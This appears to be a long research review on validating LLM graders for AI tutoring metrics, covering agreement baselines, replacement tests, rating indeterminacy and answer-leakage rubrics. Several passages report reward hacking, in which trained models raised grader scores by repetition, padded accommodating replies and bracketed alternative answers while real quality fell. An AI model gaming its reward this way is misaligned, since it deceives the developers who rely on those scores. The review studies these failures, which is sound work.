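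$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5} s(a_t, c) \;\le\; \max_a s(a, c)$$

Here $a_t$ is the option chosen for activity $t$, $c$ stands for the learner's conditions, and $s$ is the score in the table. An average can't be higher than the best single score, so a plan that uses the best-scoring option every time gets the highest possible average. The conditions $c$ also stay the same for every activity, so the index treats the learner as a beginner throughout. More accurate scores in the table wouldn't solve this.

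The trained model learned this strategy. In every scenario tested, including 200 new ones, it chose one option for each of the five decisions and repeated it across all five activities. It also stopped adapting the type of mental task to the learner, giving all 200 new learners the same option. Its average score on that decision was 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the untrained Qwen model, yet it scored higher on the overall index, which was designed to reward adaptation, at 0.42 against 0.30.

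Repetition probably wasn't the only reason the ratings fell. Educators who complained of monotony gave an average rating of 2.2, but those who didn't mention it still averaged 3.2, well below the original 4.46. Generic wording may explain part of that gap. The educators also saw a short description of each choice, and the trained model copied 748 of its 750 descriptions from a bank of 100 stock phrases.

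Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz claim too broadly that any metric which scores decisions independently and averages them rewards repetition. When an LLM grader judges each reply in light of the earlier conversation, the situation changes at every turn, and the best reply to a stuck student is no longer the best one after the student has solved the problem. Their follow-up supports this qualification, because complete repetition was the best plan in only 45 of 432 combinations of conditions when they let the imaginary learner progress between activities. But the repetitive plans still scored slightly higher than the originals (0.34 to 0.27), so this change didn't bring the index into line with the educators.

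The study concludes that a metric can be valid for measurement and still be unsafe to optimise. It doesn't quite establish this, because even before training the index's scores had no detectable relationship with educators' ratings. The plans with the lowest and highest scores received almost the same rating. The educators had given 90% of the plans a 4 or 5, which would have made a relationship hard to detect. The study does establish that the structure of a score can reward bad teaching even if every entry in the score's tables is reasonable.

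Their most practical advice is to work out what behaviour would earn a perfect score before anyone tries to reach it. On a leakage metric, a tutor could earn one by refusing every request.

### Training against an LLM grader

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, checked LLM grading against people before training on it. They wanted a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A copy of the same model graded each attempt against the person's real reply, awarding up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information.

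The researchers chose these two criteria because Claude Opus 4.5's scores on them correlated with human scores at more than 0.5 in a sample of 50. They dropped two other criteria, intention and style, because the correlations were only about 0.35. The small grader's scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5, and the grader was much cheaper to run.

During training, the grader's scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the model could reason before replying. The researchers then used two tests that did not involve the grader. The first measured the log-probability the model gave to people's real replies, where a number closer to zero means a better prediction. In the second, two people compared the model's reply with the real one without knowing which was which.

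| Model | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained against the grader | −4.4 | 0% |
| Trained against the grader, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Trained directly on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Trained directly on real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

This is reward hacking, in which training raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The models trained against the grader wrote long, overly accommodating replies, repeated details from the conversation and asked needless questions. Some put several possible replies in brackets, presumably because one might match. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned others.

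The grader was weak, and a correlation of 0.5 is modest. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger grader might have taken longer to exploit. But nobody in this study trained a model against Claude, and doing so might have found tricks that worked on Claude too. In any case, a check on 50 ordinary replies couldn't have shown how the grader would score replies that no person would write.

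### What a trial of learning can add

The most direct way to find out whether a tutor helps is to measure learning in a randomised trial. Oreopoulos and Low ran one in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Within each school, they randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which often included other practice software.

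Students in the assigned grades gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term in maths, or about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The researchers estimated the effect of a full year of active participation at up to 0.14 standard deviations. They can't say how much of this came from the AI tutor, because the assigned grades also received Khan Academy's exercises and a personal learning path. The gains were similar to those expected, based on earlier work, from Khan Academy practice without AI.

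Students also used the tutor very little. Almost all of them tried it, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages sent during exercises, 39.4% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

The trial doesn't test Khan Academy's engagement metric, because Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages into their own categories and didn't examine whether students with higher engagement scores learned more. To test the metric, researchers would have to use it to grade the same students' conversations and compare the scores with later results, ideally after randomly giving some students a version of the tutor that raises engagement.

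Bare answers are still a good example of the difference between agreement and validity. A student who types only "48" may be making the least possible effort, or may be giving exactly the kind of answer the tutor's short questions call for. Oreopoulos and Low say their data can't separate the two readings. Two raters and a grader could agree on every bare answer in the logs, and the team still wouldn't know whether to count those messages as engagement.

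Students' accuracy on the next question is quick to collect, but it may overstate how much they will remember. Oreopoulos and Low mention a smaller experiment in the same district in which access to an AI tutor improved this accuracy. The effects on a short test a week later were positive but small and imprecise.

### Using a metric that nobody has fully validated

Defenders of ordinary grader checks can reply that this standard is too demanding for most teams. Learning outcomes take a long time to measure, and the estimates are noisy even in large studies. The Tennessee trial, with 18 schools and two years of data, estimated an effect of 0.062 standard deviations per school year with a standard error of 0.035, which was not significant at the 5% level. A developer who changes a tutor's prompt every week can't run a trial like that for each version.

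Often there is no outcome data to check a metric against. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of LLM tutors. Seventy-six had evidence about the quality of the teaching or something stronger, but only ten measured what people learned, and one tested transfer to new material or later retention. Adak and colleagues point out that these counts are not failure rates, since many of the studies had other aims. Still, a developer looking for a tutoring metric already tied to lasting learning will find very little.

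How much evidence a metric needs also depends on what the team claims. Clear rules and accurate labels may be enough to support a description of behaviour, such as "The tutor stated the final answer before the student tried." But "The tutor teaches well" is a claim about the tutor's effect on students, which agreement about transcripts can't establish, however high it is. Many of the problems arise when a team measures behaviour but reports an effect. Wallach and colleagues accept that nobody can say exactly how much validity is sufficient, but they ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher.

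A metric can also be good enough for monitoring a chatbot but unsafe as a training target. A sudden rise in answer leakage after an update is worth investigating even if the metric misses some kinds of leak. Monitoring mostly involves conversations like those on which people checked the grader, whereas training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour on which nobody has checked the grader.

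A team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the best score is also optimising for the metric, though much less intensely than reinforcement learning does. Khan Academy's practice of rejecting a change if any other tracked metric gets worse is a sensible precaution. It would be safer still to keep one measure, such as how often the tutor repeats itself, out of these decisions. Teachers should also read some of the highest-scoring conversations after each change, because a chatbot that has learned to exploit the metric will do its worst teaching in them, and a team that reads only low-scoring ones will miss it.

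## How much agreement is enough when people disagree with each other

Researchers on both sides of the debate tend to consider an LLM grader good enough if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The parity claims for EUDAIMONIA and MSI-Bench rely on this standard, for example. But many studies measure the two kinds of agreement differently. They compare the grader with a pooled label, which is the majority vote, median or mean of several people's labels, but they compare people with each other individually. Researchers disagree about whether a grader that does well in this comparison is as good as a human rater.

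### Why a pooled label is easier to match

In an invented example, four teachers mark transcripts for answer leakage. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two teachers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. The majority of three teachers is right more often than any one of them, because two can outvote the third:

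$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

A grader that is also right 80% of the time matches this majority in about 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104).

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two teachers with each other | 68% |
| Grader that is right 80% of the time, with the majority of three teachers | 74% |
| Grader that is right 75% of the time, with the same majority | 70% |
| The fourth teacher, with the same majority | 74% |

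The first grader is exactly as good as a teacher but appears six points better. The second is worse than every teacher but still scores above the 68% figure. Only the last row is a fair baseline, because it compares the fourth teacher with the same pooled label used for the graders.

Raters often make the same mistakes, and some transcripts have no single right answer. Pooling their labels still removes some of each person's own bias, so the pooled label is usually easier to match than any one person's.

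### Comparing the grader with a held-out person

*Beyond correlation* (2024) warned that, on items people dispute, a grader can agree with the majority more closely than people agree with one another. It recommended reporting agreement separately for each level of human consensus. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) add a fair human baseline to this approach.

They reanalysed three datasets from software engineering. Three people had rated each of 1,163 summaries of what a piece of code does. Six had rated each of 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers record what they changed and why. Nine had rated the readability of each of 124 code snippets. The method has four steps:

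1. Sort the items into groups with high, partial and low consensus among the raters.
2. Measure the grader's agreement with the median of all the human ratings.
3. Hold out each person in turn, and measure that person's agreement with the median of the others. This gives the matched human baseline.
4. As a further check, treat the grader as one more rater and compare it with each person individually, without any pooling.

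The table gives Krippendorff's α over all items for five of the nine comparisons. "Original grader" means the best grader in the study that first published the data: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. The newer models are Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

| | People with each other | Held-out person and median | Original grader and median | Three newer models and median |
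|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary covers the content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.49–0.59 |
| Summary covers the content (Python) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.57 |
| Commit message says what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.45–0.54 |
| Commit message says why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Code is readable | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.17–0.19 |

In the last two rows, the original grader is above the usual human figure in the first column but below the matched baseline in the second. The original graders were below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons, although the gaps for "why" and readability were small enough to be due to chance.

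The comparison is still uneven, because the grader is compared with the median of all the raters and the held-out person with the median of the other raters. A median of more ratings is usually steadier, so this probably favours the grader and can't explain why its agreement was lower than the person's.

The newer models brought no consistent gain. All three beat GPT-4 on the "what" of a commit message but did worse on the "why". The comparison is a little unfair to them because they used prompts that earlier studies had chosen for older models. Those studies had also picked their best grader by its agreement with the same labels, which tends to overstate that grader's agreement. He and colleagues also tested two systems that combine several LLM agents or prompting strategies to produce a score. Both matched the human baseline on readability but fell short on most other criteria.

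None of these tasks involved chat, and grading them requires understanding code, so the same models might do better on answer leakage. The matched baseline can be used with any metric that has several raters per item.

### The trouble with selecting disputed items

On the 200 commit messages with the least consensus about "why", GPT-4 agreed with the median human rating at 0.63, and a held-out person agreed with the median of the others at 0.57. The gap of 0.06 could be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that GPT-4 grades better than a person. Comparing GPT-4's score with the 0.40 agreement between individual people would overstate its advantage, because GPT-4 was compared with a median.

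Even the matched baseline can mislead on disputed items. An item counts as disputed because these particular people labelled it differently, partly by chance. Selecting disputed items therefore picks out the cases where the human raters happen to agree least. This doesn't disadvantage the grader in the same way, because its scores play no part in the selection.

He and colleagues used two controls for this. For the commit messages, they split the six raters into two groups of three, then used one group's ratings to identify the disputed messages and the other's as the human baseline. With this split, GPT-4's lead on "why" shrank to 0.03.

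The second control puts a person in the grader's place and shows that an ordinary person can appear superhuman by this method. On the disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 for content in both programming languages. For the control, the researchers held out one human rater and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. On those summaries, the held-out rater led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

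Selecting items by how much the raters agreed also distorts the comparison at the high end. Where all the raters gave the same score, human agreement is 1.00 by definition, so any grader that makes a mistake scores lower than the humans. When the researchers held out one rater and used only the other five to identify high-consensus commit messages, the held-out rater's agreement dropped to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower on both.

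### The alternative annotator test

A developer eventually has to decide whether to use the grader. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a statistical test that ends in a yes or no:

1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the grader labels the same items.
2. The developer holds out one person, $j$. For each item, the developer checks whether the grader or person $j$ agrees with more of the remaining people. If they do equally well, both get credit.
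3. This gives two shares. $\rho_j^f$ is the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_j^h$ is the share on which the person does at least as well as the grader.
4. The developer subtracts an allowance, $\varepsilon$, from the person's share because human labels cost more. A paired t-test then checks whether the grader's share is significantly larger than what remains:

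$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

5. The developer repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ can decide whether a grader passes. Suppose we compare a grader with a held-out expert on 100 items by counting how many of the other experts each agrees with. The grader does better on 10 items, the expert does better on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, $\rho_j^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.90, so the grader would fail without an allowance. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 when the raters are experts, which lowers the threshold to 0.70, and the grader passes comfortably. For crowdworkers they use 0.1, which would put the threshold at 0.80, and 100 items would be too few to show that the grader exceeds it.

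So a pass means the grader is close enough for its price, and the test is easier to pass when the grader replaces experts. That makes sense for a team that can't afford more experts, but a pass doesn't show that the grader is as good as they are.

The researchers ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. No model passed on SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, with a plain prompt, but two did when given four labelled examples. No model passed on MT-Bench, the source of the best-known claim that graders match people, with any prompt. This is weak evidence against the models, because the MT-Bench sample had only 120 items with about two labels each.

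Results also varied within a dataset. In one, people had rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers on ten qualities. Every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five other qualities, and none passed on the remaining four. The models tended to fail where the rating needed more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

### Tests without a fixed panel

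The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items and takes three human labels for each. It calculates α for those labels, replaces one label per item with the grader's, and calculates α again. By default, α may fall by up to a tenth of the people's disagreement (1 − α). If people agree at 0.60, for example, α may fall to 0.56. The grader passes if α stays within this limit in at least 95% of the draws.

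Across 20 datasets and 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, graders passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47.3%. That figure is probably too high, because choosing among up to five prompts after seeing the results gives a grader several chances to pass by luck.

Some evidence suggests that the test picks out good graders. One image dataset came with known correct labels, so the researchers could compare each grader's accuracy with people's. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

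High human agreement doesn't guarantee that a grader will pass the test. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed at 0.90, but replacing one of the three human labels with a grader's lowered agreement to 0.61 at most. When human agreement is very low, a pass is meaningless, because a grader that labels at random can pass once human α falls below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when people agree at 0.2 or better. If three raters agree at 0.1 on which users are frustrated, the team should fix the rubric before it tests any grader.

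The result also depends on who the raters are, as in Szymanski and colleagues' study. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers drew labels from the whole pool of raters. When they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a much larger difference between experts and crowdworkers who rated the same 1,600 summaries. One grader's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the criterion, and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' just as poorly. Yet each group was fairly consistent internally, so neither was rating at random. In such a case, the claim that a grader is as good as a human means little unless the developer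 says which humans.

### Fewer categories and easier cases

Studies of conversations show a similar link between human consensus and grader performance. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a dataset of dialogues by professional writers on subjects such as tutoring and customer service. Language models proposed alternatives to the writers' next turns. Five people rated each alternative on how closely its content and style matched the original, and on whether it was reasonable to say. Agreement among the raters was low, with an average κ of 0.33.

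The table shows how often a person or an LLM grader matched the label that most people chose.

| How many people chose the same label | Person | Grader, 1–5 scale | Grader, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 34% | 76% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All 5 | 100% | 63% | 93% |

Both kinds of grading improve as human consensus rises, but yes/no labels are far easier to match than labels with five options. Part of that difference is due to chance, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. The unanimous cases also include some very easy ones, because the researchers had added random replies and simple rewordings of the original turn, and people agreed most on those.

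The "Person" column isn't a fair baseline, because each person's own label helps decide the winning one. The five-point grader's 63% can be judged without a baseline, because it covers only cases clear enough that all five people gave the same label. The grader missed that label in more than a third of them.

A developer can sometimes get around this by merging categories. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied what chatbots do when a user disputes their answer. The grader, Llama 3.3 70B, sorted replies by whether the chatbot maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced its claim. It agreed with an expert at κ = 0.52 on 320 replies, and two experts agreed with each other at κ = 0.54 on 100 of them.

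This grader made different mistakes from the people, even though the similar κ values make it as good as a person by the usual measure. On the replies that both experts had labelled the same way, it chose their label only 44.9% of the time. These were presumably the clearer cases, so a third expert should have done much better.

The sample is small, and these replies may have been unusually hard for the grader, which matched the first expert on 70.9% of the full set of 320. Even so, this is good evidence that a grader isn't interchangeable with a person just because their agreement figures are equal.

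Most of the disagreement was over how far a chatbot had revised its claim. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "softened", and "abandoned" with "replaced", the grader's agreement with the experts' shared labels rose to 85.2%. κ, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose to 0.67, both between grader and expert and between the two experts, so the improvement can't be due only to chance matches being more likely with fewer options.

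However, the merged label no longer shows whether a chatbot softened its claim. Merging "slightly frustrated" with "very frustrated" may be harmless for a support bot if the team would investigate both. But a tutoring team that merged "gave a strong hint" with "gave a light hint" might lose the distinction it cares about most.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Merging categories doesn't help when a reasonable person could defend both of the remaining labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine this situation, which they later called rating indeterminacy, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Most studies make each rater choose a single label, but raters can instead mark every label they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set".

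Suppose ten teachers judge the hint "Try subtracting 5 from both sides" without a rule that settles the case. Six say it is fine and four call it a leak. Each teacher may be certain, or all ten may think either verdict is reasonable and pick one out of habit. The labels are the same in both cases, but a grader that answers "leak" contradicts six teachers in the first case and none in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that when each rater picks one option, the labels can't reveal which case applies, even if raters make no mistakes, unless the options include one such as "either".

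In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of grader more than any other change they tested. With the missing option added, one rating per item was enough to choose graders as good as those chosen with three ratings per item without it.

The researchers also tried five models as graders of toxic comments. The existing labels combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so they had to assume what share of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". The usual method is to choose the grader that best matches the majority. If the assumed share was 20% or less, this method picked the best grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5. At 30%, it would still have picked Sonnet, which made the same decisions as people on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small, the best grader, did so on 84%.

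This example is less convincing than the theory. Mistral Small's agreement with people rose from 6% to 100% as the assumed share went from 0 to 40%. It probably labelled nearly every comment toxic, and ranked first once the assumption made nearly every comment count as toxic. The later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and again finds that forced choices can lead developers to pick a poor grader.

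A clearer rubric can remove much of this ambiguity for hints, but less of it for frustration. When a user writes "ok, whatever" and leaves, two careful readers may be unsure what it meant. A rule that forces one answer would make them agree, but it wouldn't make their judgements more accurate.

### Settling the matter for one metric

No single threshold for κ or α suits every metric. A team needs several labels per item to find out whether its own grader is close to a human rater. Three people are enough for either replacement test. A matched baseline needs at least four to work well, and splitting the raters into two groups, as He and colleagues did, takes six. For items open to interpretation, raters should also be able to mark more than one label as reasonable.

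The team should keep every person's labels separately. If a file contains only the majority vote, nobody can recover the individual labels later or use them to measure how well a held-out person would have done.

A validation study should report the grader's agreement next to a held-out person's, both overall and by level of consensus. The other raters' labels should determine which items count as disputed. About 100 items are often enough for the overall test but may leave very few in some consensus groups. In one set of 124 code snippets, only nine had low consensus, too few to support any conclusion.

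This is a lot of work for long conversations. At the pace of Singh and colleagues' annotators, four people would spend 160 to 240 hours on 100 conversations. A leakage metric takes much less time to check this way than a frustration metric, because annotators read single replies rather than whole conversations.

Disputed items need separate treatment even if the grader passes. He et al. recommend that people keep reviewing them. A team could also report them as a separate category, for example by saying that all raters saw frustration in 6% of the sampled conversations and only some raters saw it in another 9%.

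## Whether graders recognise pedagogical restraint

A tutor shows pedagogical restraint when it holds back answers so that the student does the thinking. Restraint is hard to grade because it depends on the student as well as the reply. "Try subtracting 5 from both sides" gives too much away to a student who has just read the problem, but it may be the right hint after three failed attempts.

### Why a helpfulness score misses it

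Education researchers call this trade-off the assistance dilemma. A student who gets too little help stays stuck, but a tutor who gives too much does the student's work. The transcript may not show which kind of help the student needs. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a guiding question may suit a student who is working through a difficulty but frustrate one who has been stuck for hours.

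A general helpfulness rubric does not account for pedagogical restraint, because a complete solution scores well on relevance, accuracy and detail. In *Beyond Helpfulness*, Yao, Zheng and Li propose measuring the gap between a model's results on problem-solving benchmarks and on teaching benchmarks.

One way to deal with the dilemma is to separate what the student needed from what the tutor did. Ai2, an American research institute, asks teachers whether key moments in recorded tutoring sessions called for support or for a push towards more demanding work. A language model then classifies the tutor's move, which counts as appropriate if it fits the teachers' label. This makes the grader's task easier, but developers can't use it on new conversations until teachers have labelled them. Ai2 also keeps only the majority label when teachers disagree, which hides the disagreement.

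Without such labels, people and graders may weigh the student's situation differently. *ExplainRoute* (2026), a framework for auditing programming tutors that don't give answers, had three teaching assistants and an LLM grader score the same 200 replies. The grader's scores correlated with the assistants' at 0.57, and the assistants' were 0.27 points higher on average. Most of that difference came from replies written without information about the learner's state, which the assistants scored at 3.92 and the grader at 2.82. Perhaps the assistants scored whether a reply was reasonable for any student, while the grader scored whether it suited this one. The assistants agreed only fairly well with each other, so their scores can't show which judgement was right.

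### What developers measure instead

Most metrics replace restraint with something easier to see. The most common substitute is answer leakage. In the narrowest version, which Maurya and colleagues use, a reply leaks if it reveals the final answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutors by reinforcement learning, uses a broader rule. Its grader rejects a conversation if the tutor does any of the following:

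- It states the final answer before the student has.
- It names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has tried anything.
- It lays out the whole solution and leaves the student only arithmetic or repetition.

A hint phrased as a question can still be a leak. "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as one because it supplies the step. The grader must quote the offending reply, so a developer can check its verdict quickly.

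Other metrics put replies on a scale of assistance. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, use five levels:

| Level | What the tutor's reply does |
|---|---|
| 0. Minimal | Gives no useful help with the task, for example by refusing |
| 1. Prompting | Asks the student to think or try, without pointing towards a solution |
| 2. Hinting | Points to a relevant concept, function or error |
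| 3. Explaining | Explains an approach that the student must still apply |
| 4. Solving | Gives a complete solution to the student's own task |

A low level of assistance isn't necessarily good teaching, so some metrics also assess the quality of the hint. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as scaffolded if it sets a specific sub-question that the student must solve to make progress, and doesn't answer it straight away. It separately scores whether a reply is actionable, meaning that it leaves the student with a clear next task that takes some thought. A reply that ends with "Does that make sense?" fails. These metrics all score the tutor, whereas Khan Academy's engagement metric scores the student.

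A grader can judge the same reply very differently depending on which definition it uses. Suppose a student facing 3x + 5 = 20 has written only "I'm stuck", and the tutor asks, "What do you get if you subtract 5 from both sides?"

| Definition | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maurya and colleagues, revealing the answer | No leak | The tutor hasn't said that x is 5. |
| *The Assistance Dilemma*, handing over the key step | Leak | The question names the step before the student has tried anything. |
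| Lee and colleagues, level of assistance | Hinting | The tutor points to the operation but doesn't carry it out. |
| Zhao and colleagues, scaffolding | Scaffolded | The student must answer a specific question on the way to the solution. |
| Zhao and colleagues, actionability | Actionable | The student has a calculation to do. |

Two teams could report very different leakage rates for the same tutor even if neither grader made a mistake. Measuring actionability alongside leakage helps identify tutors that simply refuse to help.

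### An error that flatters the tutor

Lee and colleagues applied their scale to chatbot replies that 203 students received during programming assignments in a university course on AI. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and its only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." The same model also graded the replies.

To check the grader, two of the researchers labelled 300 replies without seeing each other's labels or the grader's. They agreed on 95.0% of them (κ = 0.90) and settled the rest by discussion. On the 150 replies they held out for testing, the grader matched their final labels 75.3% of the time (κ = 0.53). The table covers all 300 replies.

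| Human label | Grader: Minimal or Prompting | Grader: Explaining | Grader: Solving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Hinting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Explaining | 0 | 107 | 9 | 116 |
| Solving | 2 | 57 | 116 | 175 |

The grader labelled 57 complete solutions as Explaining and made the opposite mistake only 9 times. These errors made the tutor look more restrained than it was. People found complete solutions in 58% of the sample, while the grader found them in 42%.

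Across all 14,637 replies, the grader labelled 55.2% Solving and 40.3% Explaining. In the checked sample, about a third of the replies it labelled Explaining were complete solutions. If its labels were wrong as often in the full data as in the sample, about 65% of all replies would be complete solutions. This estimate is rough because the researchers deliberately sought rarer kinds of reply when they drew the sample.

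The same error would also make improvements look smaller than they are. In the sample, the grader flagged 66% of complete solutions and wrongly flagged 7% of other replies. At those rates, if a new prompt cut complete solutions from 80% of replies to 40%, the measured rate would fall from 54% to 31%, little more than half the real drop.

The prompt may explain some of these mistakes. It included the previous exchange, the student's request and the reply, but not the assignment, so the grader may not always have been able to determine whether code solved the student's own task.

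The check shows much less about whether the grader recognises a tutor's restraint. People found only two hints in the 300 replies, and the grader missed both. They found no examples of Prompting, but the grader gave three replies that label. The high human agreement also mostly concerns the difference between Explaining and Solving, neither of which is very restrained.

The labels did relate to what students asked next. Students most often followed an explanation with a conceptual question (40.5% of the time) and a complete solution with a request for the chatbot to write something else (29.7%). The follow-ups still differed between levels when Lee and colleagues compared only requests of the same broad kind.

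The link with learning was much weaker. The students took three exams without the chatbot. Their earlier results and the kinds of messages they had sent explained 12% to 30% of the variation in scores. Adding the average level of assistance raised this by one or two percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. On the first two exams, students who had received more assistance did slightly better, and on the third they did slightly worse.

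These students hardly ever received restrained replies, so this doesn't show that restraint makes no difference. More than 95% of the replies were explanations or complete solutions, and mistakes in telling the two apart would make any real link with exam scores look weaker.

### Questions that the tutor answers itself

Zhao and colleagues studied whether tutors treat students differently according to background, such as gender or first language. Their grader was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Three researchers in AI for education labelled 180 tutor replies to simulated students. The table gives Krippendorff's α.

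| Label | People with each other | Grader and people |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer or a key step | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Scaffolded | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Actionable | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Recognises the student's mistake | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Softens the correction | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results are very good, though probably somewhat too high. The annotators refined the rubric over four workshops, apparently using the same 18 conversations that supplied the 180 replies. The grader also had the easier task of matching the annotators' consensus.

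One conversation shows an error that is not visible in these averages. The student has to name the state in which liquid and gas can no longer be told apart, and guesses "supercritical". The tutor gives the full term, "supercritical fluid", and explains it. It then asks whether the student remembers why it has that name, and immediately adds that the name has to do with passing a critical point. The grader called this reply scaffolded and actionable, but people rejected both labels, and the rubric rules out questions that the tutor answers in the same turn.

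Zhao and colleagues think the grader responded to the question mark and the words "Can you recall" without checking what was left for the student to do. The grader did label the reply a leak, but a metric that averaged the three labels would still credit the tutor with two good qualities it didn't show. The researchers argue that such errors affect all groups of students equally and so don't distort their comparisons between groups. But a developer who wants to know how often a tutor leaves the thinking to the student would get too high a figure.

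The same conversation also suggests that the grader didn't apply its leakage rule as written. Under its prompt, a question avoids leakage only if it has "no domain content", and the grader was to choose "leak" when in doubt. Earlier, the tutor had asked what happens to the boundary between liquid and gas as temperature and pressure rise. The grader marked this as no leak, although the question clearly contains chemistry. The annotators agreed, but their rubric was more lenient and allowed questions that only point the student in the right direction. So the grader matched the annotators here by departing from its instructions. One example can't show how often this happened, but a developer who relies on a strict rule should check that the grader follows it.

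### Hints in an assessment

How much a chatbot may reveal also depends on its purpose. *Beyond the Hint* (Burleigh, Han and DiCerbo, 2025) studied a Khan Academy chatbot that assesses what students understand. A student solves a maths problem and then discusses it with the chatbot. A hint is inappropriate if it reveals a concept the student is supposed to demonstrate. For example, if a student has solved 1.5x = 3 by dividing, asking "How does dividing undo the multiplication?" gives away the idea of inverse operations, although a tutor could reasonably ask the same question.

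Three experts labelled 120 replies to simulated students. All three agreed on only 53 of them, and Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two raters, was 0.19. They discussed the other 67 and settled 59, which raised κ to 0.88. This shows that they could agree on those replies after discussion, but not that they would agree on new ones. GPT-4o agreed with the final labels at κ = 0.55 when given the original definition. Telling it that merely mentioning a key concept counts as a hint raised κ to 0.63, while adding six labelled examples to the original definition instead raised it to 0.61.

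The team then turned to pilot assessments with about 7,000 high-school students. Here the experts agreed at 0.67 from the start, once the researchers had removed one problem with ambiguous criteria. The graders varied widely on the remaining 350 replies:

| Grader | κ with experts | κ when the grader reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.32 |

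GPT-4o had reached 0.63 with simulated students. Its prompt may have changed between the studies, and the researchers chose the two sets of replies differently, so the switch to real students doesn't fully explain the drop. Still, a team that had validated GPT-4o on simulated conversations and then used it on real ones without checking it again would have had a poor grader without knowing it.

GPT-4.1 seems to have flagged too many replies as hints. The researchers used it to select the 350 replies, half of which it had flagged as likely hints. The experts found only 82 hints in the whole set, so more than half of GPT-4.1's 175 flags must have been wrong. This error makes a chatbot look worse than it is, whereas the one that Lee and colleagues found makes it look better, so a developer can't assume whether a grader will be too harsh or too lenient.

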